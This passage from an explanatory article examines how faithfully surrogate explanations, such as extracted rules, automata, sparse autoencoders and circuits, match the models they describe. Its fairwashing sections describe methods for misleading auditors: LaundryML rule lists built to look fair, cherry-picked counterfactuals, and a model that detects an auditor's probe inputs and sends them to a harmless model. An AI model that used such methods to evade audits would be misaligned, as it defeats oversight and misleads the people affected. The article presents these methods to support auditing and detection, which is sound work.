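A tree trained on the data alone would show how much. If it agreed with the network as often as TREPAN's tree did, querying the network would have added nothing to fidelity. Craven and Shavlik trained such trees, but reported only their accuracy and size. In his thesis, Craven uses them as a baseline for those two measures. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained trees on the data alone, and entered their fidelity as "N/A". Computing it would have required only comparing the trees' answers with the network's. (Another control is to extract rules from a network with random weights.)

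In a few cases, the published accuracies are enough to show that extraction brought the rules closer to the network than ordinary training did, because a tree's fidelity can't exceed 1 minus the gap between its accuracy and the network's. On heart disease, the better of the two ordinary trees was right 74.6% of the time and the network 84.5%, so they could agree on at most 90.1% of patients. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1%, so the queries must have helped. On XOR, ECLAIRE's fidelity was likewise higher than the 56% that C5.0 could have reached at most. On promoters, however, the C4.5 tree could have agreed with the network on as many as 93.8% of sequences, well above TREPAN's 85.7%, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether extraction brought the tree any closer to the network.

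### Is accuracy useless when the goal is to explain?

Zhou writes that accuracy is "useless" if the goal is to understand the network. Optimizing for accuracy works against that goal, because it favors rules that correct the network's mistakes, which are often what the analyst most needs to understand.

Accuracy is still worth measuring. Zhou and Bewley both warn against rules that are more accurate than the network, but nobody can notice this problem without measuring the accuracy of both. In a task with two answers, an analyst can also use the accuracies to work out how the disagreements divide between the network's mistakes and its correct answers, which fidelity alone does not show.

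Comparing fidelity with the two accuracies can also reveal errors in published results. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics task with two answers, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a network accuracy of 97.9%, a rule accuracy of 91.4% and a fidelity of 94.6%. These can't all be right, because with those accuracies fidelity can be at most 93.5%. The network's accuracy is the figure most likely to be wrong, since the paper gives the same figure, with the same margin, for a breast-cancer task.

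Researchers who report both scores often have both of Zhou's goals in mind. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues want to explain and debug networks, but they include accuracy because people may also want to use the rules as a model in their own right. Reporting both scores is reasonable as long as readers know which one matters for which purpose, but it is a problem to expect a single method to be best at both. A hospital that plans to replace its network should choose the more accurate rules, even if they match the network poorly, whereas one that will keep using the network needs rules that reproduce its mistakes.

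Accuracy is not a substitute for fidelity either. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) extracted rules from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They observe that earlier researchers compared methods for such models by accuracy and neglected fidelity. Across 14 datasets, with at most four rules per model, their method and an older one called SIRUS both averaged 80% accuracy. But SIRUS's rules were more faithful to the forest, disagreeing with it on 5.4% of cases, compared with 10.7% for theirs.

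Eshbaugh gives a different reason for checking accuracy. People may use a surrogate to learn about the world as well as the network. A doctor who reads rules extracted from a diagnostic network may take them as facts about the disease. Then accuracy matters, and high fidelity can be misleading, as in Eshbaugh's insurance example. If the doctor only wants to know how the network makes its diagnoses, the accuracy of the rules is no reason to trust them.

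When the correct answers are available, the most direct solution is to report how often the rules match the network's errors alongside overall fidelity, as Lal and Mithal did for NN2Rules. This matters more as networks improve, because their mistakes then count for less in overall fidelity.

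## Can rules agree with a network and still misstate its reasons?

Rules can match every answer a network gives and still name the wrong reason, because inputs that always occur together can stand in for each other. Suppose the bank's network refuses every applicant under 25 and approves everyone else. It also receives the length of each applicant's credit history, but ignores it. In the bank's records, every applicant under 25 has a credit history shorter than five years, and every older applicant has a longer one. An analyst who sees only the answers might write the rule "if the credit history is shorter than five years, refuse; otherwise, approve":

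| Applicant | Share of records | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, short history | 30% | refuse | refuse |
| Under 25, long history | 0% | refuse | approve |
| 25 or over, short history | 0% | approve | refuse |
| 25 or over, long history | 70% | approve | approve |

The rule's fidelity is 100%, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it. A refused 22-year-old might try to build a longer credit history, which the network ignores.

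The analyst can find the mistake with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input made to see what it causes. Changing an applicant's age and leaving the credit history alone changes the network's answer but not the rule's. TREPAN would probably get this case right, because it draws each value separately and so invents some 40-year-olds with short histories. (Real applicants like that might also turn up later, which is a separate problem of how surrogates behave on new inputs.)

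Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use a similar case to prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading. Their model has two numerical inputs that are always equal. The model uses only the second, while the explanation uses only the first. They also show that the inputs need not be perfectly correlated. A misleading explanation with high fidelity exists if a second model can closely match the original without the input that the explanation omits, and readable rules without that input can closely match the second model.

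A surrogate can also use an input that the target model doesn't. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the formula, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. The linear formula could give weight to race simply because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

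### External and internal fidelity

Bonasera and Carrizosa call agreement on outputs *external fidelity* and agreement between decision-making processes *internal fidelity*. The credit-history rule has perfect external fidelity but poor internal fidelity.

Researchers often test internal fidelity by ranking the inputs by importance in each model and comparing the rankings. One measure of how similar two rankings are is Kendall's tau:

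τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the network's ranking is income, missed payments, age, job, and the rules' ranking is income, age, missed payments, job. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

One way to measure an input's importance is to shuffle its values among the applicants and count how many answers change. In the example above, shuffling the ages would change about 42% of the network's answers and none of the rule's. Shuffling the credit histories would do the reverse, so the comparison would show that the rule and the network rely on different inputs.

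The test has limits. Bonasera and Carrizosa warn that importance scores can be misleading when inputs are correlated, which is when the test is most needed. Two models can also rank their inputs identically but combine them differently. Changing several inputs together can reveal the difference if it affects the answers. If the answers are always the same, finding a difference requires looking inside the models, for instance by testing their internal activations.

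In their comparison with SIRUS on 14 tasks, Bonasera and Carrizosa measured both kinds of fidelity for four methods, using forests of 500 small trees. For internal fidelity, they compared the inputs in the rules with the top 5% of the forest's inputs by importance. The F1 score is twice the number of inputs on both lists, divided by the total length of the two lists. They also counted how many of the forest's trees contain at least one condition that appears in the rules. The averages were:

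| Method | Disagreement with forest | Overlap of inputs (F1) | Trees sharing a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 0.57 | 6% |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 0.26 | 18% |
| Bonasera and Carrizosa's method | 10.7% | 0.55 | 36% |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 0.15 | 11% |

RuleFit matched the forest's answers slightly more often than Bonasera and Carrizosa's method, but its overlap with the forest on important inputs was less than half as high. The two internal measures also ranked the methods differently. SIRUS scored highest on important inputs but lowest on shared conditions, partly because its rules contain few conditions. Bonasera and Carrizosa's method had an advantage on shared conditions because it favours rules whose conditions recur throughout the forest.

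### Rule lists designed to mislead

A company can exploit the gap between external and internal fidelity. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the practice as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, for instance by presenting a fairer surrogate as its explanation. They measure unfairness as the difference in how often two groups receive favourable answers.

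A surrogate can hide a lot of a network's unfairness by changing a few of its answers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the bank, and the network approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. A surrogate that copies the network but approves 50 more women has 95% fidelity and approves 60% of each group.

Aïvodji and colleagues' program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

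(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β sets how much fairness counts and λ penalises long lists. The program produces many candidates, and the company can pick the most convenient. Aïvodji and colleagues tested it on random forests that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether offenders would reoffend. From the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

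| Task | Fidelity | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Importance rank of sensitive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (gender) | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 | 2nd in forest, last in list |
| Reoffending (race) | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 | 5th in forest, 13th in list |

A fidelity of 74.8% is poor when there are only two possible answers, so the income result is more worrying. An auditor could detect the problem with both rule lists from the change in rank, but only if they can run the forest.

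Explaining one decision at a time makes fairwashing even easier. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, the program looked for a rule list covering her and similar people. With a high enough β, it found each woman a list that had zero unfairness and matched the forest's decision about her.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to four datasets and several types of model, with linear surrogates as well as rule lists and trees. Linear surrogates that were at most half as unfair as their target models had fidelities above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. Fidelity was similar on people whose data had played no part in building the surrogate, and when a surrogate was compared with a different model. One surrogate agreed with its own neural network on 95% of cases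 and with three other models on 93% to 95%. An auditor who checks fidelity on new people, or after the company updates its model, would therefore usually find nothing wrong.

Fairwashing is possible because many surrogates have nearly the same fidelity. Vidal and Ferry describe the underlying pattern, in which models can perform almost equally well while relying on different inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk by finding the fairest surrogate at a given level of fidelity. If that surrogate is much fairer than the target model, a company could use it to mislead people about the model's fairness.

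### How misleading explanations affect trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a program should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most strongly favored previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then did the opposite. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, they built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also extracted three sets of rules from it, all with similar fidelity. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

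| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but a difference between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be chance. The instructions had warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six other students could explore several explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Exploring several explanations may therefore be a remedy, but six people are too few to establish that.

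### When one average hides a subgroup

A surrogate can also mislead unintentionally if it matches the network much more often for some groups than for others. If it agrees with the network on 95% of 900 applicants from one group and 60% of 100 from another, its overall fidelity is 91.5%, but someone in the smaller group would have little reason to rely on it.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps on four tasks: predicting income, bar exam results, death in intensive care and reoffending. For each task, they used four methods to explain a neural network and a simpler model. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time with a simple linear model. The other two methods fit a single surrogate to the whole dataset, either a small decision tree or a sum of curves, one per input.

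The gaps were largest for the neural network that predicted bar exam results. For the racial group with the worst explanations, LIME's fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below its average, although overall fidelity was above 85%. The shortfall was 13.5 points for the sum of curves and 11.5 for the tree. For predictions about intensive care and reoffending, no group was more than 1.2 points below average with any of these three methods.

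The group with the worst explanations isn't always the minority. On income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with the lower fidelity was 6.9 points below average. Those figures imply that this sex made up about two-thirds of the people.

Explanations that used fewer inputs often had wider gaps, so making an explanation shorter can make it less fair. Training LIME's linear models to focus on the cases they got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four tasks, but giving each group equal weight when training the trees mostly didn't help. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend telling users about the gaps that remain.

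### Can an auditor detect a misleading surrogate?

In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) tested for fairwashing by comparing a surrogate's fidelity across groups. They found significantly larger gaps in surrogates built to mislead than in honest ones. But Balagopalan and colleagues found large gaps in honest surrogates too, so a gap alone doesn't prove manipulation.

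Equal fidelity across groups doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will show the network's gap in approval rates either. If the bank's surrogate approves 25 more women and 25 fewer men than the network, both approval rates become 55%, and fidelity is 95% in each group. The direction of the disagreements reveals the change, because the surrogate's approval rate is 5 points too high for women and 5 points too low for men. The difference between these errors is 10 points, which equals the gap the surrogate hides. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general.

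Some models can defeat tests based on interventions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that pairs a biased model with a detector. The detector picks out the unusual inputs that an auditor invents and sends them to a harmless model, while the biased model still handles real applicants.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a successful defence against this attack on LIME and SHAP. The defence uses AXE, a score from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) that measures how well the inputs named in an explanation predict the model's outputs. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. But it couldn't show whether the bank's network uses age or credit history, because both predict the network's answers equally well.

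Explanations that are true of the model can still mislead if the provider chooses which ones to show. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied statements about what would have changed a decision. A bank might tell a woman whose loan application it rejected that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, and leave out that being a man would also have been enough. In one of their experiments, the provider claimed to choose explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, marital status or relationship. An auditor who knew the provider's stated procedure would have found no suspicious explanations in the first ten cases and eight in the first hundred.

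### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that nobody should rely on surrogate explanations for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell whether their own case is one of them. If the surrogate were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.

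One reply is that an approximate explanation can include estimates of where it fails. TREPAN estimates fidelity separately for each leaf of its tree, so a bank could tell applicants whether the tree is reliable for people like them. Rules can also leave some cases unanswered. Bonasera and Carrizosa note that when no rule applies to a case, or several do, the user can use the original forest's prediction.

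*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives explanations that are exact within a limited scope. On three credit datasets, every test case that fitted one of its partial rules received the positive decision that the rule predicted. In the same test, LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. Exactness was easier here because the hidden models were interpretable. For a complicated network, stating where a surrogate fails answers only part of Rudin's objection, since a leaf with 99% fidelity can still be wrong about the network's reasons.

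The other reply is that an exact surrogate may be too large to read. NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to reproduce a network with nine hidden units. A forest can always be rewritten as rules, but 500 trees with three levels of tests give up to 4,000 rules. Bonasera and Carrizosa allowed at most 15 in their experiments on such forests. An exact list could replace the original model, but people would still want a shorter, approximate account.

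Rudin would rather avoid the choice by using a readable model from the start. COMPAS, for example, is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. Her argument is strong when a readable model exists, but nobody has one that can do what a language model does.

Rudin also proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The credit-history rule perfectly summarizes the network's predictions on the bank's records, and is misleading only if it is taken to explain why the network made them.

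## Does a surrogate that matches on familiar inputs match on new ones?

A surrogate that matches its target model on familiar inputs often matches it less well on new kinds of input. The bank's credit-history rule agreed with the network on every past applicant only because all those aged 25 or over had long histories. Suppose the bank opens branches in a region where 20% of applicants are 25 or over but have short histories because they have only just opened their first account. The network approves these people and the rule refuses them, so the rule's fidelity there is 80%, although neither has changed.

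Researchers usually measure fidelity on inputs they held back when building the surrogate, but these normally come from the same source as the rest. Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity was similar on new people, but those people came from the same datasets. Fidelity doesn't always fall on inputs of a different kind, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*. Eshbaugh's linear formula for house prices, for instance, matched the network about equally well inside and outside the income range used for training.

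### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Sequences can be any length, but a test set only includes sequences up to some maximum length. A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Researchers have long explained such networks by extracting *finite automata*. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a fixed number of possible states and exact rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton that rejects any string with three 0s in a row needs four states. Three of them track whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three 0s in a row have already appeared. The automaton rejects a string if it finishes in the fourth state.

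Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that a trained network's states form clusters, and guessed that the clusters correspond to the states of an automaton. Their algorithm divides the range of each of the network's N units into q equal intervals, which gives q^N boxes. It starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, records which box the network's new state falls in, and repeats this from every new box until it finds no more. Each visited box becomes a state of the automaton, and a standard procedure then merges states that behave alike. Different values of q can produce different automata, so Omlin and Giles choose the smallest one that classifies all the training strings correctly.

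They trained 25 networks on 1,000 short strings that a random ten-state automaton had labelled, then measured errors on longer strings. They didn't report fidelity, but the task has two answers and the extracted automata were almost always right, so the error rates determine it closely:

| Test strings | Networks' errors | Automata's errors | Implied fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 99.2% |
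| 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 95.4% |
| 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 95.4% |

The networks made more than five times as many errors on long strings because their internal states became unstable. An automaton doesn't have this problem because it is always in exactly one of its states. Fidelity therefore fell by almost four points, and on long strings the automata repeated at most about one in 200 of the networks' mistakes. This was a success for Omlin and Giles, who wanted to recover the original language, but someone using the automata to explain the networks would have missed the networks' main weakness.

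### Searching for disagreements

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) replaced the fixed boxes with a search for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree. Their method uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a *counterexample*, a string on which they differ, which L* uses to propose a corrected automaton.

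Running the network answers a membership query. Answering an equivalence query exactly is probably infeasible, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton. They build it by dividing the network's states into regions, starting with a single region, and compare it with L*'s automaton by tracing the two in parallel. When the automata disagree about a string, running the network shows which is wrong. If L*'s automaton disagrees with the network, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the second automaton's regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

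Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters, as in "(a(b)c)". The networks were right on all of their roughly 44,600 training strings, which had parentheses nested up to 11 deep. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues also ran L* with counterexamples drawn from random strings. Each run had 400 seconds (GRU and LSTM are two designs of recurrent network):

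| Network | Source of counterexamples | Fidelity on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Guided search | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Guided search | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings are of little use here because almost all of them are unbalanced, and even a poor automaton rejects those. The only balanced six-symbol string nested three deep is "((()))", and drawing six symbols at random from the 28 would produce it about once in 480 million tries.

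If a surrogate disagrees with its target on a share d of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ. If they disagree on one input in a thousand, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. Ruling out a disagreement rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 random tests, all showing agreement. Even then, the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. A guided search is a stricter test because it looks for inputs where the surrogate is most likely to fail.

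The search can also reveal mistakes by the network. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The method never produced a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes it had one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Even when the search runs out of counterexamples, this doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, because the second automaton only approximates the network.

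### When the extracted automaton is better than the transformer

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted this method to one-layer transformers. They trained the transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. Where a transformer had learned its language well, the method usually recovered exactly the right automaton.

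The results were different for parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On average, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the long strings they were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. In two runs out of three, the method still returned the correct automaton for parity, so someone who saw only the automaton would conclude that the transformer had learned the task. Near the end of the strings, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers on only 50% of answers.

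A surrogate can also closely match a network on new inputs when the network's accuracy is very low. Adriaensen and Maene trained other transformers only on strings made entirely of 1s, so they never learned that a 0 makes a string invalid. Near the end of the test strings, these transformers got every answer wrong, and the automata extracted from them gave the same wrong answers.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract short programs instead of automata. They translate a small transformer into a program that computes the same thing, apart from a simplified rescaling step. Because this program is far too long to read, they remove or simplify parts of it while trying to preserve its answers. They call the result faithful if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs, where a match means that every scored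 prediction for that input is the same.

The method often found short programs for transformers that worked on strings longer than those in their training data, but it failed on transformers that didn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that the transformers that failed on longer strings rely on more tangled mechanisms, in which case there may be no short program to find.

### Simplified transformers and balanced brackets

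Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether surrogates for transformers keep their fidelity on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. After "([]{", for example, if the next character is a closing bracket, it must be "}". They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

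The models appeared to work in two steps. The first layer calculated the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer used the depth to find the most recent bracket still open. It compared a *query* for the current position with a *key* for each earlier position, where each query or key is a list of 32 numbers. The better a key matched the query, the more the model attended to that key's position.

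Friedman and colleagues built three kinds of surrogate, each of which changes only the second layer's attention:

- **Projection** finds the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most across 1,000 training sequences, and discards the rest. The technique is called singular value decomposition.
- **Clustering** replaces each query and key with the nearest of a few typical values, much as Omlin and Giles replaced a network's states with boxes.
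- **One-hot attention** gives all the attention to the best-matching key instead of spreading it over several. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on any data.

They compared the surrogates with the original on three kinds of test sequence. Some had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence but different bracket types, just as "([])[]" and "{()}{}" share a pattern. Some had new patterns, and some were nested more deeply than the training sequences. The original was almost perfect on new patterns and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

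With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected model gave the same answers as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns it often gave different answers, even though the original was still almost always right. Clustering produced similar gaps between familiar and new patterns.

The surrogates' errors suggest a reason. When they picked the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. There is always an even number of brackets between a bracket and its partner, and the queries and keys strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even. The surrogates kept this information but blurred finer differences in depth. Those differences seem to matter less on familiar patterns, so testing only on familiar patterns would not have revealed the loss.

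A surrogate with eight dimensions failed at some nesting depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original model succeeded. At shallower depths, the two made similar kinds of mistakes, so the surrogate could help explain the original's errors there but not at new depths. The directions that separate the deepest levels may vary little in the training sequences, in which case projection would discard them.

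The version with one-hot attention closely matched the original model on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket but gave other brackets enough to change its answer. For example, if it gives 40% of its attention to the correct "[" and 30% to each of two "(" brackets, it may predict ")", while the one-hot version predicts "]".

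A surrogate that generalises better than its target is unfaithful, just as rules that correct a network's mistakes are. Using the one-hot model to predict how the original handles deep nesting would lead someone to expect too few mistakes.

### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained transformers with four layers, each with four attention heads, on about 200,000 Java functions. They then simplified one head at a time by projection and, among the characters that the original model predicted correctly, counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

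Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005), although the test compared only three trained models. Agreement did not clearly differ on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other parts of real code help predict which bracket comes next.

The largest gaps were on words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. When Friedman and colleagues reduced one head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to copy from earlier text, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. The gaps were smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the characters nearby. An average over all characters would therefore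 understate how badly the surrogate copies names in a new language.

Agreement was also lower where the original's prediction was wrong, and the main results leave those cases out.

Surrogates are not always less faithful on new inputs. In another experiment, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The surrogates were about as faithful on new phrases with "jump" as on familiar inputs, even though "jump" had appeared only on its own in the training data. They were slightly less faithful on long sequences.

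Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting a surrogate to more varied data could close some of the gaps. It might not close all of them, because projection could still drop a feature that matters for new inputs but accounts for little of the variation. They simplified only one part of a model at a time, and expect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

### Worst cases for circuits

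A circuit's output can differ sharply from its model's even on the kind of prompt used to find the circuit. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the worst disagreements between three published circuits and their models. They ran each circuit on 1,000 prompts, replacing the activations outside it with those from each of 1,000 other prompts, for a million combinations.

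One of the circuits completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a necklace to", where the answer is "Anna". The KL divergence between the full model, GPT-2 small, and the circuit averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. It would be that high if the model were certain of a token and the circuit gave that token a probability of less than one in two million. Many of the prompts with the highest divergence mentioned a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become important when the object is romantic.

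A circuit that completes a range of years did better. Its largest divergence was 5.31, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. These tests were harsher than the original ones because the replacement prompts could differ in more than the names. But they show that an average can hide a recognisable group of failures, just as some pruned circuits fail mainly on prompts that name two people of the same gender.

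### Do sparse dictionaries transfer to new kinds of text?

For models with billions of parameters, much of the recent evidence concerns the dictionaries of features that researchers learn with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features, then rebuilds the activations from those features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. The difference between x and x̂ is the *reconstruction error*. Training reduces this error only on the training text, so a dictionary may miss concepts that are rare there but that the model knows well.

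Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how well two general-purpose dictionaries rebuild activations on specialised text. The scores below are the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, so 1 would be perfect:

| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
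| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

Both dictionaries did much worse on chemistry than on general text, but only Qwen's did much worse on Russian. How well a dictionary transfers therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the text. These scores compare only activations, so they don't show how often the model's prediction would change if it ran on the rebuilt activations.

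Koriagin and colleagues then trained a small second dictionary on the errors of the first. With 1,024 extra features, Qwen's score on Russian rose to 0.725, and its score on general text stayed the same. When they instead retrained the whole dictionary on UN debates, the score on those debates rose to 0.850, but the score on general text fell to 0.515.

Other studies find that the training text matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on medical text reconstruct activations on medical text better than general dictionaries do. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines a direction in a small chat model's activations linked to refusing requests. A dictionary trained on web text couldn't express this direction as a few readable features, but one trained on chats did better. An analyst with only the web-text dictionary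 could wrongly conclude that the model has no clear representation of refusal.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained dictionaries on text generated by the model itself. These dictionaries' reconstructions varied less in quality across datasets than those of dictionaries trained on web text, but their features were no more consistent across training runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, only about a tenth of the features reappeared when training started from different random weights, with either kind of text.

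Even if a dictionary contains a feature that works on new inputs, researchers may not find it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) searched Gemma 2 dictionaries for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Features that worked across datasets existed, but the standard search method failed to find them.

Surrogates can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data combined the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders failed to rebuild the missing combination, even when their training included the correct features. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, succeeded. This suggests that some failures come from the quick formula an autoencoder uses to choose features,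 which a better dictionary of features alone wouldn't fix.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The number of active features in a dictionary may also help show that an input is unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 and its dictionaries on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to new stories. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active in one of the later layers. The number of active features also rose with typos in Llama 3.1 8B.

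Suresh and colleagues combine the two warning signs, poor reconstruction and unusual features, in one score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training text and pᵢ is the share of training inputs on which feature i is active. A feature active on half of the inputs adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1% of them adds about 4.6 times its strength.

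Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar text. The dictionary could also be causing them, since it too was trained only on clean stories. Either way, a high score is a reason to compare the model's predictions with and without the rebuilt activations before relying on the features.

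## Are circuits in language models scored on matching the model or on doing the task?

Researchers score circuits both ways, and the most common score mixes the two. That score compares the circuit's average performance on a task with the whole model's. A circuit can therefore score 100% even if it gives different answers from the model on many prompts.

### How do researchers find and test a circuit?

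Many studies of circuits, including uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's, use a task called *indirect object identification*. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer the *name movers* away from "John", so these copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence instead.

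To find a circuit, researchers describe the model as a graph. Its *nodes* are parts such as attention heads and MLPs, and its *edges* carry the output of one node to a later one. Researchers measure or estimate how much the model's output changes when they ablate each node or edge, and keep those with the largest effect. To test the circuit, they ablate everything outside it, run the model on the prompts and compare its output with the full model's.

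An ablated part still has to pass something on to later layers, so researchers must choose a replacement for its activations:

- **Zero ablation** uses zeros.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average activations over a set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the activations from another prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names.
- **Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses constants chosen to do as little harm as possible.

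Researchers usually measure performance by the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Here the difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It is positive if the model gives "Mary" the higher probability, and a difference of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John".

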